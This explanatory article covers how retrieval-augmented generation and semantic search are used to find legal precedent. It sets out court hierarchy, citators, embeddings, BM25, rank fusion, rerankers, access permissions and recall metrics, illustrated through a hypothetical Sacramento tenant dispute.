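# Retrieval-augmented generation for legal research: finding precedent by meaning and judging whether the search was thorough

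## What a legal researcher has to find

Legal research means finding the law that governs a question. In common law countries such as the United States and England, much of that law is in judges' written decisions, so lawyers preparing a matter spend much of their time looking for earlier cases. They long used printed indexes, and from the 1970s also databases that match the words of a query. Newer tools also search judgments by meaning and pass the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Whether such a tool has found the right cases depends on what a court will accept as authority, which is only partly a matter of how closely a case's facts resemble the client's.

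### Precedent and the hierarchy of courts

A precedent is an earlier court decision that a later court must or may follow. The doctrine of following precedent is called stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a precedent partly determines what the law is, rather than just being good evidence of it. A later court may therefore have to follow a decision it thinks was wrong.

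Only a small part of a judgment is binding. A typical judgment contains the facts, the disputed question of law, the court's reasoning and ruling on that question, and the outcome. The binding part is the holding, which is the ruling on a point of law that the court needed to settle to decide the case. Other remarks about the law (obiter dicta) are not binding. Most cases set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and dispute only the facts.

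Judges rarely label their holdings, so the reader has to work them out. In the Encyclopedia's example, a court held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a person who fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling could be about beverages, consumables, or anything that can injure people if its maker is careless. There may be no single sentence that settles this, so lawyers read the whole judgment to find the right level of generality.

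The researcher must also check which court decided the case. Binding authority is law that the court hearing the matter must follow. All other authority is persuasive, and counts only as far as its reasoning convinces that court. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a handout from Georgetown's law school, sets out the American rules. The federal system has 94 district courts at the bottom, 12 regional courts of appeals (the "circuits") above them, and the Supreme Court at the top. A court must follow the higher courts that cover its territory, so a district court in North Carolina must follow the Fourth Circuit and the Supreme Court. A decision of the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, can only persuade it, however similar the facts. A court of appeals also follows its own past decisions unless it has a better reason to depart from them than disagreement.

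Each state has its own hierarchy of courts. Federal district and circuit courts do not bind state courts, though the Supreme Court does on questions of federal law. Court names can also mislead, since the Court of Appeals is the highest court in New York but an intermediate one in Virginia. In an earlier Georgetown guide, Schafer (2018) notes that in most circuits an "unpublished" opinion is only persuasive, even when it comes from a court of appeals whose published opinions would be binding.

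A case can match the client's facts almost exactly and still not bind the court concerned. It may come from another state or from a court of the same rank, or the helpful passage may be a remark rather than the holding. A higher court may also have overruled the case since, which the text of the original judgment will not show.

### The manual routine

Law schools teach a fairly standard order of steps for legal research. In CALI's *The Research Process*, a chapter in an open textbook, the researcher begins with the facts and then defines the scope by identifying which jurisdiction's law applies, which court will hear the matter, and what the question is.

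The researcher next turns to secondary sources, which are treatises, legal encyclopedias and articles that explain the law but are not law themselves. Going straight to the cases is often slower. The Boston College Law Library's *Basic Legal Research Process* recommends reading secondary sources first because a good one supplies the legal terms of art and points to the statutes and cases that matter.

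With those terms in hand the researcher writes queries. The traditional form is Boolean, which joins words with operators such as AND and OR:

> (landlord OR lessor) AND (heat OR boiler) AND "constructive eviction"

This returns every document that contains at least one word from each bracket and the exact phrase at the end, and nothing else. The researcher has to think of the synonyms. CALI advises starting narrow, broadening if too little turns up, and looking for binding authority first. *Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026) summarises a survey in which legal researchers, like recruiters and healthcare information specialists, still preferred Boolean queries and had mixed feelings about letting software rank results by relevance.

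Researchers can also find cases through headnotes, which publishers' editors write. A headnote is a short statement of one point of law in a judgment, printed above the opinion and linked to the passage it came from. Editors keep each one to 800 characters where possible, generally follow the court's own language, and include enough context for a reader who does not have the opinion, according to the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), a copyright ruling over the use of headnotes to train an AI search engine. The West Key Number System then classifies the points of law. It has more than 400 topics and nearly 100,000 distinct legal points, according to Thomson Reuters' *Efficient legal research*.

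Key numbers are useful because an editor has read each case and decided what it is about. A researcher can therefore find cases on a concept even when the usual terms never appear in the opinion, as Isom tells students at the University of San Diego in *Key Numbers & Headnotes*. Finding the right number in the outline is harder. Stanford Law School advises starting from a relevant case instead of browsing down from the top, so the method works best for someone who already has one good case. It also depends on the editor having noticed the point the researcher cares about.

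A researcher who has found one good case can find others through citations. The researcher reads the earlier authorities that the court relied on, then uses a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and flags whether a court has overruled, reversed or doubted it. The Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification* lists the main American citators: KeyCite on Westlaw, Shepard's on Lexis and BCite on Bloomberg Law.

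The citator check is also the last step before a researcher relies on a source. According to Vanderbilt University, Shepard's uses a red stop sign to warn that a court may have overruled or reversed a case, and a yellow triangle to mark milder treatment. For example, a later court may have criticised the case or "distinguished" it by finding that it did not apply to different facts.

The flags are useful, but they are editors' judgments, and editors miss things. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) reports a study by the law librarian Paul Hellyer of 357 pairs of cases. In each pair, the later case cited the earlier one, and at least one of the three citators had flagged the treatment as negative. All three agreed that it was negative in 53 pairs. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reused Hellyer's annotations, dropped the pairs on which reasonable experts might differ, and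 still had 329, so honest ambiguity seems unlikely to account for much of the disagreement. A clean flag is therefore weak evidence that a case is sound, and a warning flag is a reason to read the later case.

CALI says that no single sign shows when a researcher should stop, but that someone who has answered the question, followed the standard avenues and keeps finding the same authorities is in a good position to do so. This rule is sensible, but it can fail when all the queries share one vocabulary, because the same cases will keep coming back whether or not other relevant ones exist.

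### One wrong in three vocabularies

In a hypothetical dispute, a tenant in Sacramento tells a lawyer that the boiler broke in November, that black mould has spread over the wall by her son's bed, and that the landlord ignored her texts. She moved out in January, and the landlord now wants rent for the rest of the year.

She talks about a boiler, mould and texts, but older cases describe this kind of wrong in terms of possession. Every lease contains a "covenant of quiet enjoyment", a promise that the landlord will not substantially interfere with the tenant's use of the place. Open Casebook's *The Covenant of Quiet Enjoyment* explains that the difficulty was whether a tenant had suffered an "eviction", and could stop paying rent, when miserable conditions had driven them out but nobody had changed the locks. Courts that said yes called it constructive eviction.

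Newer cases use the language of contract. In *Lemle v. Breeden* (1969), decided by the Supreme Court of Hawaii, a tenant suing to recover $1,190 in deposit and rent pleaded both constructive eviction and, on the same facts, breach of an "implied warranty of habitability", an unwritten promise that a dwelling is fit to live in. The court's summary describes constructive eviction as "an admitted judicial fiction" and the warranty as the natural consequence of treating a lease as a contract. A year later, the D.C. Circuit held in *Javins v. First National Realty Corp* (1970) that the law implies such a warranty into leases of urban dwellings covered by the city's housing regulations. The Supreme Court of California adopted the warranty in *Green v. Superior Court* (1974), observing that the highest courts of a rapidly growing number of states had rejected the old rule that a landlord had no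 duty to keep the place habitable.

A keyword search for "boiler" and "mould" finds judgments that happen to use those words, but misses American ones that spell the second "mold". A search for "constructive eviction" finds the older line of cases and any later ones that still mention it. A lawyer who learned only one of the two doctrines could run a dozen careful queries without finding the other. Search by meaning is supposed to close this gap, but does so only partly. On Canadian judgments, *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) found that basic set-ups always did better on queries written in a legal expert's style than on those written in a layperson's.

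The two legal phrases also differ in meaning. Constructive eviction concerns a tenant who has left, whereas the tenants in *Javins* were facing eviction for unpaid rent and raised the housing code violations as a defence. A good search finds both lines of cases, but the lawyer still has to work out which rule fits a woman who moved out in January. The lawyer also has to sort the cases by authority. *Green* binds a trial court in Sacramento, while *Lemle* and *Javins* are only persuasive there, even if their facts are closer to the mould and the boiler.

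### Recall and precision

Researchers who test search systems use two measures. Recall is the share of all relevant cases that the search found. Precision is the share of the cases it found that are relevant.

Suppose the database holds 20 cases relevant to the Sacramento tenant's question. A broad query returns 25 cases, of which 10 are relevant. Its recall is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and its precision is 10 out of 25, or 40%. A narrower query returns 8 cases, of which 7 are relevant, so precision rises to 88% and recall falls to 35%. The second list is much easier to read, but it omits 13 of the relevant cases.

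A lawyer can judge a search's precision by reading the results, but cannot calculate its recall, because outside a test nobody has counted the relevant cases beforehand.

Which cases are missing matters more than how many. The tenant's lawyer needs the leading case, the decision that sets the governing rule, which here is *Green*. She also needs any adverse case. Suppose a California appellate court has held that a tenant who never gave written notice cannot rely on the warranty (this case is invented too). The landlord's lawyer will argue that texts do not count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a later court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it, so the tenant's lawyer has to give the court a reason to distinguish this one. Schafer lists the usual reasons, including that the damaging passage was not part of the holding, or that the facts differ in a way that matters.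 She cannot offer any of them if she has not found the case, and the landlord's lawyer has a strong incentive to find it. A search that returned 19 of the 20 relevant cases would have 95% recall, but missing this one could still lose the tenant her case.

Researchers and practitioners disagree somewhat about whether recall or precision should come first. Verberne and colleagues classify case law retrieval as a high-recall or even full-recall task and warn of legal repercussions when a search misses relevant documents. Yet the survey they summarise found that lawyers, unlike patent and medical searchers, favour precision. Both can be right, depending on the task. Much everyday research needs one solid authority quickly, and someone pays for the time spent on irrelevant cases. The full-recall standard is appropriate when the outcome of a matter depends on a contested question.

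### Search followed by writing, and the two kinds of case file

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection and gives the text it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Johnston, in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, traces the method to a 2020 paper by researchers at Facebook. The search can match keywords, or it can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings lie close together. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare RAG to an open-book exam, because the model can draw on the retrieved judgments as well as on what it retains from training. They also point out that law is hard for RAG because most retrieval systems measure relevance by the similarity of texts, while legal relevance also depends on place and date. A passage setting out the "undue burden" test from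 *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* closely matches the text of a question about abortion restrictions, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022.

What such a system can find depends on the collection behind it, and lawyers use "case files" for two quite different ones. The first is the body of published judgments, which is where precedents are. The second is a firm's or a court's own records of its matters: briefs, memoranda, correspondence, motions, orders. Johnston mentions a product from the start-up Harvey that lets law firms run RAG over their own databases. (Searching the parties' documents for evidence, known as e-discovery, is a separate task with its own methods.)

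The second kind is useful at the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender, where lawyers handed a case outside their specialty already used to ask colleagues for old briefs on the same problem. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, built them a tool that searches 2,896 appellate briefs from the last 25 years, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives. A good brief surveys an issue and gathers the precedents on it, so finding one saves much of the work of finding the cases. The team had also tried searching all state and federal case law, but worried that without a citator the tool would return opinions that were no longer good law. The internal documents partly address this problem because they include alerts about overturned cases.

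An office's own files have different limits. They are confidential, so Stammbach and colleagues could not release the defenders' collection and had to build a public substitute for other researchers to test on. A brief also presents only one side's argument, binds no court, and may predate changes in the law, so a defender who finds exactly the right paragraph still has to read the judgments it cites and check each one in a citator.

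## How semantic search finds a case that uses different words

The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, and added semantic search to its website in May 2026. *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener* (Gao, 2026) gives the example query "tenant evicted for having a dog". A keyword search returns only opinions that contain those words, while a semantic search can also find one about a landlord who removed a renter for breaking a pet policy. Free Law Project has published its model, its training data and much of its code, so CourtListener is a convenient system to follow from start to finish.

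### Preparing the judgments

Courts publish judgments in many formats, and the first step is to extract clean text and basic facts about each case. In *UK-PRBENCH*, Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026) did this for 64,284 judgments from the UK National Archives. They used the archive's XML files, in which tags mark the parts of a document, and extracted each judgment's citation, date and sequence of paragraphs. They then used text patterns to find every reference to an earlier case, along with any paragraph numbers the judge had cited.

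Duplicates also have to be removed, because three copies of one judgment take up three places in the results. *CanLegalRAGBench* merged two collections of Canadian decisions, put the citations into a common format, and then manually compared any decisions from the same year that were similar in length.

Choices at this stage determine what the search can find. According to Free Law Project's *The Citegeist Relevancy Engine*, CourtListener leaves very short decisions out of semantic search, such as a Supreme Court order that reads only "AFFIRMED", because they have little meaning on their own. That is reasonable, but such an order may be the only sign that a higher court upheld a ruling, and a researcher has to find it by keyword or through a citator.

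The system next splits each judgment into chunks because the encoder, the model that produces embeddings, can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Gao (2025) in *Enhancing Legal Research with Domain-Adapted Semantic Search*, older encoders read about 512 tokens, or roughly one page, and discard the rest. Without chunking, the system would index a thirty-page judgment by its first page alone, which is often procedural history.

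Free Law Project's program adds sentences to a chunk one at a time. When the next sentence would take the chunk past 480 tokens, the program starts a new chunk that begins with the last two sentences of the old one. This overlap matters for a sentence like "That rule does not apply here", which is unclear without the sentence before it. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to make an extra chunk from the end of each chunk and the beginning of the next.

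Each chunk then needs labels for the case name, citation, court, jurisdiction and date. A passage reading "the lessor had abandoned his duty to supply heat" doesn't show that it comes from Ohio in 1931. Developers usually keep these labels in separate fields, where a filter can use them. They can also add the labels to the chunk's text before embedding it, so that they affect the embedding. *StrucChunk* (2026) recommends this for a document's headings and structure, because general embedding models don't use anything stored separately. Adding the word "California" to a chunk moves its embedding slightly towards questions about California, whereas a filter on the court field excludes every other state.

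### Turning text into numbers and comparing them

The encoder converts each chunk into an embedding. CourtListener's embeddings have 768 numbers each, according to *Semantic Search* (2025), Free Law Project's technical description of the model. The same encoder later converts the user's query. A short prefix marks each text as a document or a query, because a question and its answer are different kinds of text. Gao explains that an encoder without suitable training may group "My name is Jane" with "I am John" instead of with the question it answers, "What is your name?"

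The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

> cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it gives a result between −1 and 1 that depends only on the embeddings' directions. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, so the bottom equals 1 and can be ignored.

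Made-up vectors of three numbers each are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the Sacramento tenant's query, about a broken boiler and a landlord who ignored her, has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). An old constructive-eviction case has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a case about a tenant who simply fell behind on rent has (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1.

> Constructive eviction: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 0.96
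>
> Rent arrears: (0.8 × 0) + (0.6 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.36

The constructive-eviction case comes first, and nothing in the calculation required it to share a word with the query.

Real scores are often lower. Gao compared a passage about a shareholder's lawsuit brought in bad faith with three questions. The matching question scored 0.49, one about partnership assets scored 0.23, and one about patent applications scored −0.08. The order is right, but the same post suggests that a working system might drop results below a threshold such as 0.9, which would have excluded the correct passage in this example. A cosine score is useful for ordering results from one model, but it is not a percentage of relevance.

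The system embeds the whole collection in advance and stores the results, so at query time the encoder has to process only the query. Free Law Project stores its embeddings in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, and recomputes an opinion's embeddings when its text changes. Comparing the query with every chunk in a large collection would be slow, so CourtListener uses an approximate nearest neighbour algorithm, which examines only the most promising part of the index. This is faster, but it can occasionally miss a close chunk. The system then lists the judgments that contain the closest chunks it found.

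### How the encoder learns which texts match

An encoder places constructive eviction near a complaint about a boiler only because of its training. The standard method is contrastive learning, which shows the model texts that belong together and texts that do not. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, set out the form that many later systems follow. Each training example has a question, a passage that answers it (the positive) and several that do not (the negatives). The model's error, or loss, on that example is:

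> L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁⁻) + … + exp(sₙ⁻)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the question and the positive, and each s⁻ is the similarity between the question and a negative. As s⁺ rises further above every s⁻, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. Using the illustrative scores above, with the constructive-eviction case as the positive and the arrears case as the only negative, the loss is 0.44. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 1.04. Training calculates how each of the model's internal settings affects the loss, adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples.

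Many newer models, including the Turkish legal encoders described in *Mecellem Models* (2026), divide every similarity by a small number called the temperature before applying the formula. Cosine scores cannot exceed 1, so without the division even a perfect model would have a sizeable loss. At a temperature of 0.05, the gap of 0.6 between the two cases becomes 12 and the loss almost vanishes. Training then concentrates on examples where a wrong passage is nearly tied with the right one.

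The choice of negatives matters a great deal. The ones that take the least extra computation come from the same training batch. In a batch of 128 questions, the passages for the other 127 can serve as negatives for each question. Most of these are easy, because a model needs little legal knowledge to tell a passage about a boiler from one about a patent. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore added one "hard" negative per question, a passage that shared many of the question's words but didn't contain the answer. *ReaKase-8B* (2025) applies the same idea to whole legal cases.

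For a lawyer, the hardest negatives are cases that look right but do not apply. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (Saka, 2026), a paper from the vendor JudicialMind, describes choosing negatives from other jurisdictions with similar terminology, from periods before the law changed, and from neighbouring doctrines. A later passage describes taking them from the same jurisdiction, field and period, so the exact method is unclear. The first approach could teach the model that an Ohio rule is a poor answer to a California question, and the second could teach it to distinguish cases by finer points than place and date. Premasiri and Ranasinghe go further and take their negatives from the same judgment as the correct paragraph.

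A case that nobody has labelled relevant may still be relevant, because judges do not cite every case that would support them. If a training set counts every similar but uncited case as a negative, it trains the model to push some good precedents away from the questions they answer. *Mecellem Models* describes one safeguard, which is to score the candidates with a second model first and discard any negative that scores too close to the positive.

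In the UK collection, the matching pairs come from citations. The paragraph in which a judge cites an earlier case serves as the query, and the cited paragraph is the right answer. Premasiri and Ranasinghe replaced the citations with placeholders because a model could otherwise learn to match case names instead of legal content.

Free Law Project trained its model on queries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each chunk of an opinion, GPT-4o produced one question that the chunk answered and a similar-looking one that it did not. The training set had 2,828 chunks from 315 opinions, and training took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The model picked the right question 96.3% of the time before training and 99.8% afterwards. The test was easy because there were only two options and the questions came from the same generator as the training data. The instructions also asked for general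 questions that avoided the details of the case, whereas a tenant might type three lines about mould, a boiler and unanswered texts. Free Law Project acknowledges that real queries may differ from its synthetic ones and planned to collect some after launch.

### Why keyword ranking can reverse the order

Boolean search either returns a judgment or does not. Most keyword engines today also rank what they return, commonly with a formula called BM25, which comes from work in the 1980s and 1990s. It gives a judgment points for each query word it contains:

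> score = Σ IDF × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

The sum runs over the words in the query. For each word, f is the number of times it appears in the judgment, L is the judgment's length, and L_avg is the average length in the collection. The constants k₁ and b are often set at 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, rewards rare words. If n of the N judgments in the collection contain the word, a common version is:

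> IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose the query is "landlord heating rent", the collection has 10,000 judgments, and both cases from the cosine example are of average length. The older constructive-eviction opinion uses the words "lessor" and "furnace". The arrears opinion uses "landlord" throughout and mentions heating once, in a list of service charges. The counts are again invented.

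| Query word | Judgments with the word | IDF | Count in constructive-eviction case | Points | Count in rent-arrears case | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| landlord | 1,000 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1.92 |
| heating | 100 | 4.60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.09 |
| rent | 2,000 | 1.61 | 3 | 1.15 | 12 | 1.46 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.15** | | **5.47** |

BM25 scores the arrears case far higher, the reverse of the cosine ranking. The single mention of heating adds more to the score than the twelve mentions of rent, because few judgments contain the word "heating". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, so doubling the mentions of rent to 24 would add only 0.07 points. The formula also discounts a word's appearances in a judgment that is longer than average.

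Keyword engines have features meant to reduce this dependence on exact words. CourtListener reduces words to their roots, so that "running" matches "run", and has a list of nearly 1,000 synonyms. Free Law Project built that list from the most common acronyms in legal documents, so it helps with acronyms like "IRS" but probably not with ordinary words like "lessor".

Exact matching suits a search for a section number or a party's name, where a lawyer wants only those characters. Free Law Project also points out that keyword search is predictable and lets users explore results in depth, because it returns everything that matches, while semantic search returns only the top results. Someone who needs to show that a search was thorough may care more about seeing every match than about the quality of the first page of results.

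Both kinds of search on CourtListener also rank decisions from higher courts further up and older decisions further down. *Green*, the 1974 California Supreme Court decision that governs the Sacramento tenant's claim, therefore moves up for its court and down for its age. Age is an unreliable guide to a case's authority, because a leading case may be fifty years old and still bind every trial court in the state.

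### Merging the two lists

Since the two methods fail on different cases, many systems run both and merge the results, but their scores are on different scales. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) retrieves Chinese precedents with a weighted sum of the BM25 score and the cosine similarity. With equal weights and no scaling, the arrears case in the running example would get 2.92 and the constructive-eviction case 1.06. The BM25 scores would determine the order almost entirely because they are larger numbers. A weighted sum therefore needs scaling or a well-chosen weight.

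Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each case's position in each list. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give the formula:

> fused score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

Each case's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists in which it appears. A case ranked 3rd by one method and 5th by the other scores 1/63 + 1/65 = 0.0313, while a case ranked 1st in one list and missing from the other scores 1/61 = 0.0164. Without the constant 60, the second case would score higher, with 1 against about 0.53 for the first (1/3 + 1/5). The constant limits how much one method can promote a case that the other ranks low or omits. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 after a pilot experiment with 30 search configurations, and found that nearby values worked about as well.

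This preference for agreement can push down the cases that semantic search is meant to find. A constructive-eviction case that shares no words with the tenant's query may be first in the semantic list and absent from the keyword list. Under the formula, any case that ranks 61st or better in both lists will rank above it in the merged list. A researcher who suspects that relevant cases use different words from the query should therefore check the semantic list as well as the merged one.

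CourtListener switches to hybrid search when the user puts words in quotation marks. Gao (2025), in *Semantic Search API Now Live!*, explains that a purely semantic search may miss a term the user requires, and advises putting such terms in quotation marks to make sure they appear. According to the 2026 announcement, however, the system runs keyword and semantic searches in parallel, and a top result may be either an opinion with the exact phrase or one that is a strong match in meaning. Lawyers used to Boolean searching, where a quoted phrase is a strict condition, should check that the phrase appears in the opinion.

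### Reading the query and the case together

An encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, a single list of numbers, before anyone asks a question. Search is fast because the embeddings are already stored in the index, but each one has to serve every possible question. Karpukhin and colleagues note that there are more expressive ways to compare a question with a passage, and that they gave these up so they could process the passages in advance.

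A reranker brings that closer comparison back for a short list. It is a model that processes the query and one retrieved text together and scores the text's relevance. For the Sacramento query, a passage about a tenant who moved out and a passage about one who stayed and withheld rent may have very similar embeddings. A model that processes "moved out in January" alongside each passage has a better chance of telling them apart. The model has to run once for every pair, so using it on the whole collection is impractical. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, the system fetches four times as many documents as it needs (for example, forty to return ten), scores each against the query and keeps those with the highest scores.

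Rerankers also learn from positives and negatives. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026) argues that random negatives are often too easy because legal relevance is fine-grained, and compares ways of choosing harder ones after an embedding search. The training includes the known correct documents even when the first search failed to retrieve them. In real use, a reranker can only reorder the cases that the first search retrieved. If it reads the top forty, it can move a good case from 35th place to 2nd, but it cannot recover a leading case that came 41st. CourtListener had no reranker when Free Law Project described the model in November 2025.

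### Rewriting, repeating and planning the search

Another way to close the vocabulary gap is query rewriting, in which a language model adds legal terms and synonyms to the query before the search runs. For example, it might add "constructive eviction", "implied warranty of habitability", "lessor" and "failure to repair" to "The boiler broke and my landlord ignored me". Even a keyword search can then find older cases that use those terms.

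*When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules to control how a language model rewrites the query. One rule tells the model to add synonyms, related terms and common variants for each key legal concept. The system joins the rewritten query to the original and runs a BM25 search on Chinese cases. A second language model improves the rules by trial and error over as many as 500 steps. At each step it proposes a rule, tests combinations of rules on 100 practice queries, or votes to drop a rule that is not helping. The rules are in ordinary language, so a lawyer can read them and see why the search included a term, which is harder with an embedding.

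In iterative retrieval, the system searches, has a language model draft an answer from the results, adds the draft to the query and searches again. *CanLegalRAGBench* tested a version with three rounds, which narrowed the gap in ranking quality between lay and expert queries. The researchers think this is because an answer usually resembles a judgment more than a question does. For example, if a tenant writes about mould and the draft mentions habitability, the second search includes the term courts use.

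The draft can also make the search worse. If the first round finds only constructive-eviction cases, the draft will discuss constructive eviction and add more of that doctrine's vocabulary to the second query. The warranty cases may then rank even lower. Running a separate search on the original query is an easy precaution.

An agent is a language model that can decide for itself which searches to run. It typically writes a plan, runs a search, reads the results and chooses the next search, repeating this until it judges that it has enough. For the Sacramento tenant, it might look for California cases on habitability, find a discussion of constructive eviction in one of them, search for that, and then look for decisions in which the tenant lost for lack of proper notice.

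Commercial vendors now sell tools of this kind. Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI in 2026* says that the Deep Research feature of its CoCounsel product plans a research strategy, searches Westlaw and the company's Practical Law guides, evaluates the authority and jurisdiction of its sources, and writes a report with citations. This marketing copy doesn't explain how the product weighs authority or decides when to stop searching. The process resembles the manual routine that law schools teach, which is encouraging, but searches planned by one model can all miss the same doctrine, just as one lawyer's queries can. A log of the queries would help a lawyer spot doctrines that the model didn't search for.

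### Passages, whole judgments and filters

No single chunk size suits every question. A small chunk usually concerns one point, so its embedding represents that point precisely, but the chunk may separate a rule from an exception two paragraphs later. A large chunk keeps them together but mixes in other matters. Free Law Project got better results from a model trained on chunks of about 512 tokens than from one trained on chunks of up to 8,192. It thinks the likely reason is that shorter chunks gave the model many more training examples, so the result is weak evidence about the best chunk size for legal text. On the Canadian cases, larger chunks generally did better, though the largest were 8,192 characters, or very roughly 2,000 tokens.

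Some researchers use a document's content to decide how to split it into chunks. In *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Legal Question Answering over Indian Supreme Court Judgments* (2026), a model labels each sentence by its function, such as fact, argument, statute, precedent or the reasoning behind the decision, and the system groups sentences with the same label into chunks. This could stop a search from returning a losing party's argument as though the court had said it. However, the method depends on the labels being right, and it can separate a ruling from the facts that limit it.

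A search system can also index whole judgments instead of passages. Premasiri and Ranasinghe argue against this because a judgment may deal with several issues, and only a few paragraphs may bear on any one query. A single embedding for the whole text mixes the issues together, and the lawyer still has to find the right page. They also built an intermediate version in which each paragraph comes with the ones before and after it.

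Whole-case embeddings can still work if the text is condensed first. *ReaKase-8B* represents each case by its facts, issues and reasoning. It leaves out the final decision, which is short and adds little to the search. As a result, cases the tenant won can lie close to cases the tenant lost. This helps lawyers find adverse authority, but it can mislead them if they assume that similar cases had the same outcome.

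A system can also discard irrelevant documents first and then rank the passages in those that remain. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) describes an earlier method that works this way. This saves work, but the first step may discard a judgment that deals with the tenant's point in only one paragraph of eighty.

Applying a filter before the similarity search is better for finding authority than applying it afterward. Suppose a system retrieves the 100 closest chunks in the country and then removes everything from outside California. If only six of the 100 are Californian, the lawyer gets six results, although the collection may hold many more that ranked just below the cut. A system that filters first finds the 100 closest Californian chunks, but the approximate search can be slower or less accurate when few chunks pass the filter.

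A court filter drops a case without warning if the case's record lists the wrong court. A filter for California's state courts also removes federal decisions that apply California law, along with *Lemle* and *Javins*, which could still persuade a judge. It therefore makes sense to search the binding courts first and then again without the filter. Saka's model instead feeds a set of learned numbers for the jurisdiction into each embedding. This favours cases from the right jurisdiction without excluding the rest, so it cannot replace a filter when the lawyer needs only binding authority.

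### Searching a firm's own files

The same steps work on a firm's own memos, briefs and correspondence, but the material is messier. One memo may exist in several drafts, and the labels must include the client, the matter, the author and whether the document is final. An encoder that works well on judgments may do less well on these documents, so a firm should test any encoder on its own files. Free Law Project, for example, lists court filings and other documents that are not case law as outside its model's intended use.

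The firm also has to decide where the encoder runs. Many of the strongest models are available only through an outside company's servers, which means sending that company the text of every document. With a model on the firm's own machines, "no data leaves your infrastructure", as *How I Built Lightning-Fast Vector Search for Legal Documents* puts it. The same article warns that one provider lets customers opt out of having their data used for training, but that the choice does not reach back to data they have already submitted. Running a model locally need not take special hardware: Saka reports that a compressed version of the JudicialMind model handles 180 queries a second on one core of an ordinary server processor. (The duty of confidentiality that makes this matter is a subject for later.)

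Access permissions need even more care. Lawyers in a firm may not all be allowed to open the same files, and a firm sometimes has to screen some of its lawyers from a matter because of a conflict of interest. The system must apply these limits before it ranks anything, partly for the same reason as with jurisdiction. If a lawyer is allowed to open only two of the twenty closest documents, filtering after ranking leaves two results instead of the twenty closest documents the lawyer is allowed to read.

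The more serious reason is that confidential information can leak. If a RAG system checks permissions only when it displays the list of sources, a memo the user isn't allowed to see may already have been passed to the language model, and its contents may appear in the answer even if the link is hidden. A screened lawyer could even infer from a notice that "18 results are hidden" that the firm has handled a similar dispute.

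Every part of the search, including the keyword list, the semantic list, the reranker and any further searches by an agent, therefore has to run with the access rights of the person asking. Giving an agent a system account that can open everything would bypass those rights. Each chunk must carry the permissions of its source document, and the system should check them against the firm's current records, because a copy made at indexing will be out of date as soon as the firm puts up a new screen.

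Semantic search is likely to rank old memos too high. A 2012 memo headed "Can a residential tenant stop paying rent when the heating fails?" is closer to a lawyer's question about withholding rent than almost any judgment, since another lawyer wrote it to answer nearly the same question. But like the public defenders' old briefs, it binds no court and may be out of date. Its author may also have been working for a landlord or on a lease in another state, such as Nevada.

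The memo is still useful for finding authority. A well-designed system would extract its citations, fetch those judgments from a current database, and pass them to the language model as separate sources, with the memo marked as internal work. If the memo and the judgments are supplied as chunks that look alike, the model may present a colleague's summary as the law. The usual citator check on those judgments can also lead the lawyer to newer cases that the memo's author never saw.

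## Whether semantic search finds more of the right cases than keyword search

Researchers have compared the two methods many times, and the results conflict. On questions about Canadian law, the best semantic set-up scored about three times as high as the keyword method BM25. On a large Chinese collection, BM25 had better average recall than all three embedding models tested. Much of the conflict arises because the teams used very different queries and had different ways of deciding which cases counted as correct.

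### How researchers score a ranked list

Every test needs a gold set, the cases it counts as correct for each query. Recall at k is the share of the gold set that appears in the first k results, regardless of their order. Recall at 10 measures how much of the gold set a lawyer would find by reading ten results, while recall at 1,000 matters mainly when a reranker will sort the results before the lawyer reads them. If the gold set has 20 cases, recall at 10 can't exceed one half.

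Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) rewards a search for putting correct cases near the top:

> DCG@k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)
>
> nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of a perfect ranking)

The sum runs over ranks 1 to k. In the simplest version, relᵢ is 1 if the case at rank i is in the gold set and 0 if it isn't. A correct case adds 1 to the sum at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10.

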